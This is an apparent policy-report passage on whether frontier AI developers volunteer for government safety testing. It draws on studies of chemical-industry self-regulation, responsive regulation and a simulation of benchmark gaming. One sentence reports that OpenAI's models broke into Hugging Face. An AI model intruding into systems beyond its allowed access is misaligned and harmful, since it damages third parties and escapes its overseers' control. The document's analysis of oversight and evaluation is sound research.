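American chemical manufacturers created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of their trade association had to adopt it. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox examined whether members were reducing pollution faster than other chemical companies. At the time of their study, the association had never expelled a member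 for falling short.

King and Lenox used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and products. Members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but they found no evidence that it helped. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members could easily have credited the programme with a general trend.

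Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to join Responsible Care. This need not contradict the participation model, in which the riskiest developer stays out longest, because a company could join without letting anyone test it. A heavy polluter could therefore share in the programme's good name with little risk of exposure, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". A public pledge on AI safety could be used in the same way, but a developer that gives AISI an unprotected model takes a real risk of exposure.

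In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also enforces environmental law, started a voluntary programme called 33/50. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Only 1,294 of the 10,167 companies invited joined, but they were responsible for 58.8% of the releases in 1990.

Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, followed 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. They estimated that by the end of that period, joining the EPA's voluntary pollution reduction program had reduced a plant's chance of an inspection by 26% and its chance of enforcement action by 44%, although the EPA had said that joining would not affect how it enforced the law. In their sample of 325 manufacturers, a company that had recently faced enforcement action was about 12 percentage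 points more likely to join.

Companies therefore seem to have joined partly to avoid inspections, which supports including avoided sanctions in the model. Innes and Sam found some evidence that companies feared boycotts, but none that they joined to attract environmentally minded customers, so reputation may have mattered more as protection than as a way to sell products. Stricter liability laws made no clear difference to who joined.

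Researchers disagree about how much the programme reduced pollution. Innes and Sam put the reduction at more than 45% of participants' average earlier releases, most of it in the first year. They cite earlier estimates of less than 19%, or of no effect after allowing for general trends. Khanna later reassessed the programme using individual plants and found that participants cut releases faster, but the effect weakened under further analysis. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014) found that another EPA scheme, the Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers, had no robust effect on emissions.

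Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept promises to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

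The lesson that voluntary schemes work better with a watchful regulator behind them probably applies to AI, but the size of the effects probably doesn't. Chemical plants reported their emissions every year to a public database, which let researchers compare thousands of plants. There are only a few frontier developers, and there is no comparable record of how dangerous their models are. A plant's emissions last year are also a fairly good guide to its emissions this year, while a new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

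The nuclear industry may be a closer comparison. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators police one another. The institute has few members and is backed by a government regulator that can close plants. The institute had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, and an accident at one could damage them all. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so they had less to lose than AI developers do by being open with each other.

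In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a later summary of this research from the Tuck School of Business, King wrote that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. The more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators combine cooperation with threats. A regulator would start by trying to persuade a company to comply. If that failed, it would issue a warning, then impose fines, and in the worst cases suspend or revoke the company's licence. If the company started to cooperate, the regulator would return to milder measures.

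Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected the regulator to settle most cases by persuasion, at the bottom. Persuasion works better when a company knows that tougher measures will follow if persuasion fails. The regulator also needs the middle steps, because if its only penalty is to close a business, companies may doubt that it would do so for a minor offence.

The EU's system for AI resembles this pyramid most closely, because regulators can start with informal dialogue and escalate to fines and restrictions on a model. AISI can only persuade companies. The United States has testing agreements at the bottom and export controls at the top, with little in between.

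Responsive regulation also depends on rewarding cooperation, as the EPA apparently did by inspecting participants less often. Anthropic cooperated with American testers but still faced export controls on Fable 5.

This theory is hard to apply to AI because a regulator that takes months over each step may still be asking about one model when the developer launches the next. Close cooperation can also make a regulator too friendly with the companies it oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and take part in its negotiations, but the secret American framework allows neither.

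### A simulation of the evaluation ecosystem

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) uses a computer simulation to study how companies and others respond to AI tests. The simulation includes six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. The developers, regulator and funders make decisions each month, using language models in one set of runs and fixed rules in another. The regulator applies increasingly severe measures, much as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

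Each developer has a level of ability in six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. Each benchmark gives these areas different weights, which the developers cannot see. A developer's score is the weighted sum of its abilities, plus some random error, and its published score never falls. Developers use their scores to guess which abilities carry the most weight and invest in those. Customers need a somewhat different mix of abilities, so a developer can improve its scores more than it improves its product.

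Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each benchmark score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. They then compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose test questions the evaluator withholds. The private questions also weighted the six abilities slightly differently.

Developers can't prepare for the exact questions in a private test, so its scores might be more accurate. In the runs with language models, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and grew on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the runs with fixed rules, the gap changed in the same direction as in the language model runs on 12 of the 13.

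The clinical benchmark shows how a private test can mislead. The benchmark mainly measured knowledge, but developers had invested more in reasoning. The private questions gave reasoning more weight, so scores rose even though the models were no better for clinical users. As a hypothetical example, if a developer's model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning, moving a tenth of the total weight from knowledge to reasoning raises its overall score by 0.02.

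This matters for government institutes that keep their test questions secret, because secrecy makes it harder to prepare for a test but doesn't ensure that the test measures the right thing. The finding is only a hypothesis, though, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and have not tested it on real benchmarks. They also left out the tests that developers run internally to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

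The simulation does not compare mandatory with voluntary evaluation. Dave and colleagues suggest an experiment that would come closer, in which a developer promises to spend a certain amount on safety and the regulator later checks and penalises it if it broke the promise.

### Whether companies volunteer to forestall law

The 33/50 programme offers some indirect support for Hersey's suspicion that companies volunteer for testing partly to hold off stricter laws. Innes and Sam found that companies were more likely to join if they operated in states where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had more members. Campaigners in those states had a better chance of winning stricter laws, so companies there had more reason to show that new laws were unnecessary.

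OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits this explanation less well. That September, it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that could delay a model's deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for it.

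But a company can support one law to avoid a stricter one. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI endorsed a weaker version of a Massachusetts safety bill than the one Anthropic had endorsed a few weeks earlier. After its models broke into Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI may also have decided that some regulation was inevitable. The most likely explanation is that its motives changed. Voluntary testing could help prevent a law while one seemed unlikely, but once a law seemed likely, OpenAI had more to gain by influencing what it required.

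### Whether companies want to burden rivals

A rule can help a company if it costs the company's rivals more. Innes and Sam considered whether this motive encouraged firms to join the 33/50 programme. In theory, research-intensive companies in concentrated industries might cut pollution voluntarily to encourage standards that their rivals would struggle to meet. Companies that spent more on research were slightly more likely to join, but industry concentration made no clear difference. Research can also make it cheaper to cut pollution, so the link with research spending is weak evidence that companies wanted to hurt their rivals.

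In AI, this suspicion has centred on a joint request that OpenAI and Anthropic made in the summer of 2026. According to one unnamed source quoted by Axios, they asked the Trump administration for "an equal playing field", in which the review framework would cover all highly capable models, open-weight or closed. Both companies make money by selling access to closed models. Axios observed that a company's business model can help predict its position on open-weight AI. Nvidia, for example, benefits from every new model that increases demand for its chips.

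There is a good safety argument for the request, since publishing a model's weights doesn't make its hacking skills less dangerous. But the framework could delay OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and not those of open-weight rivals, so the two companies would have had reason to make the same request even if they cared only about competition. The request is therefore weak evidence of their motives.

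The companies' support for state laws is more informative, because the laws they backed place their main duties on large developers and spare small competitors most of the burden. This is evidence against the idea that the two companies support regulation mainly to hold back start-ups, though they might still want to slow down larger rivals.

The administration did not grant the request. Its framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August that the administration was considering adding open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both commented on the draft, so being consulted did not guarantee them what they wanted.

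Extending the framework to open-weight models might make little difference to Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. In the participation model, these developers gain little from the US government's goodwill. Stronger measures could hinder research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

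### Whether compulsion makes companies less candid

Short and Toffel found that plants kept their promises better when they had made them without an explicit threat. This gives some support to the argument that companies share less under compulsion, although keeping a promise is different from speaking openly to an inspector. The plants that made promises without a threat may have been more committed from the start. Close surveillance by regulators also made plants more likely to keep their promises, which suggests that oversight and cooperation can coexist.

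The evidence from AI companies is mixed on the claim that they offer less under compulsion. The document that Anthropic wrote for California's law is thin, which fits the claim. But voluntary cooperation has not always produced full disclosure either, as the EU's AI Office found when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents. A good test would compare how open a developer was before and after the law required it to give access, but the EU's powers are still too new for that.

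Compulsion could also lower average candour simply by changing which firms take part. In the invented example, the sanction brings in a developer with a 0.3 chance of a bad result. That developer has three times as much to gain from hiding problems as the one that joined willingly. Evaluators might find it less helpful, but they would still learn more about its model than if it had stayed out.

Governments can also encourage companies to take part by making a bad result less damaging to them. For example, officials could promise to keep findings confidential while the developer fixes a problem, or not to use them as grounds for a penalty. Suppose this halved the cost of a bad result in the example from 100 to 50. The second developer would now join without any sanction, because its gains of 30 would exceed its costs of 25. The third would still refuse, but the expected sanction needed to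 bring it in would fall from just over 40 to just over 10. However, officials who promise too much might be unable to act when a test shows that a model is unsafe to release.
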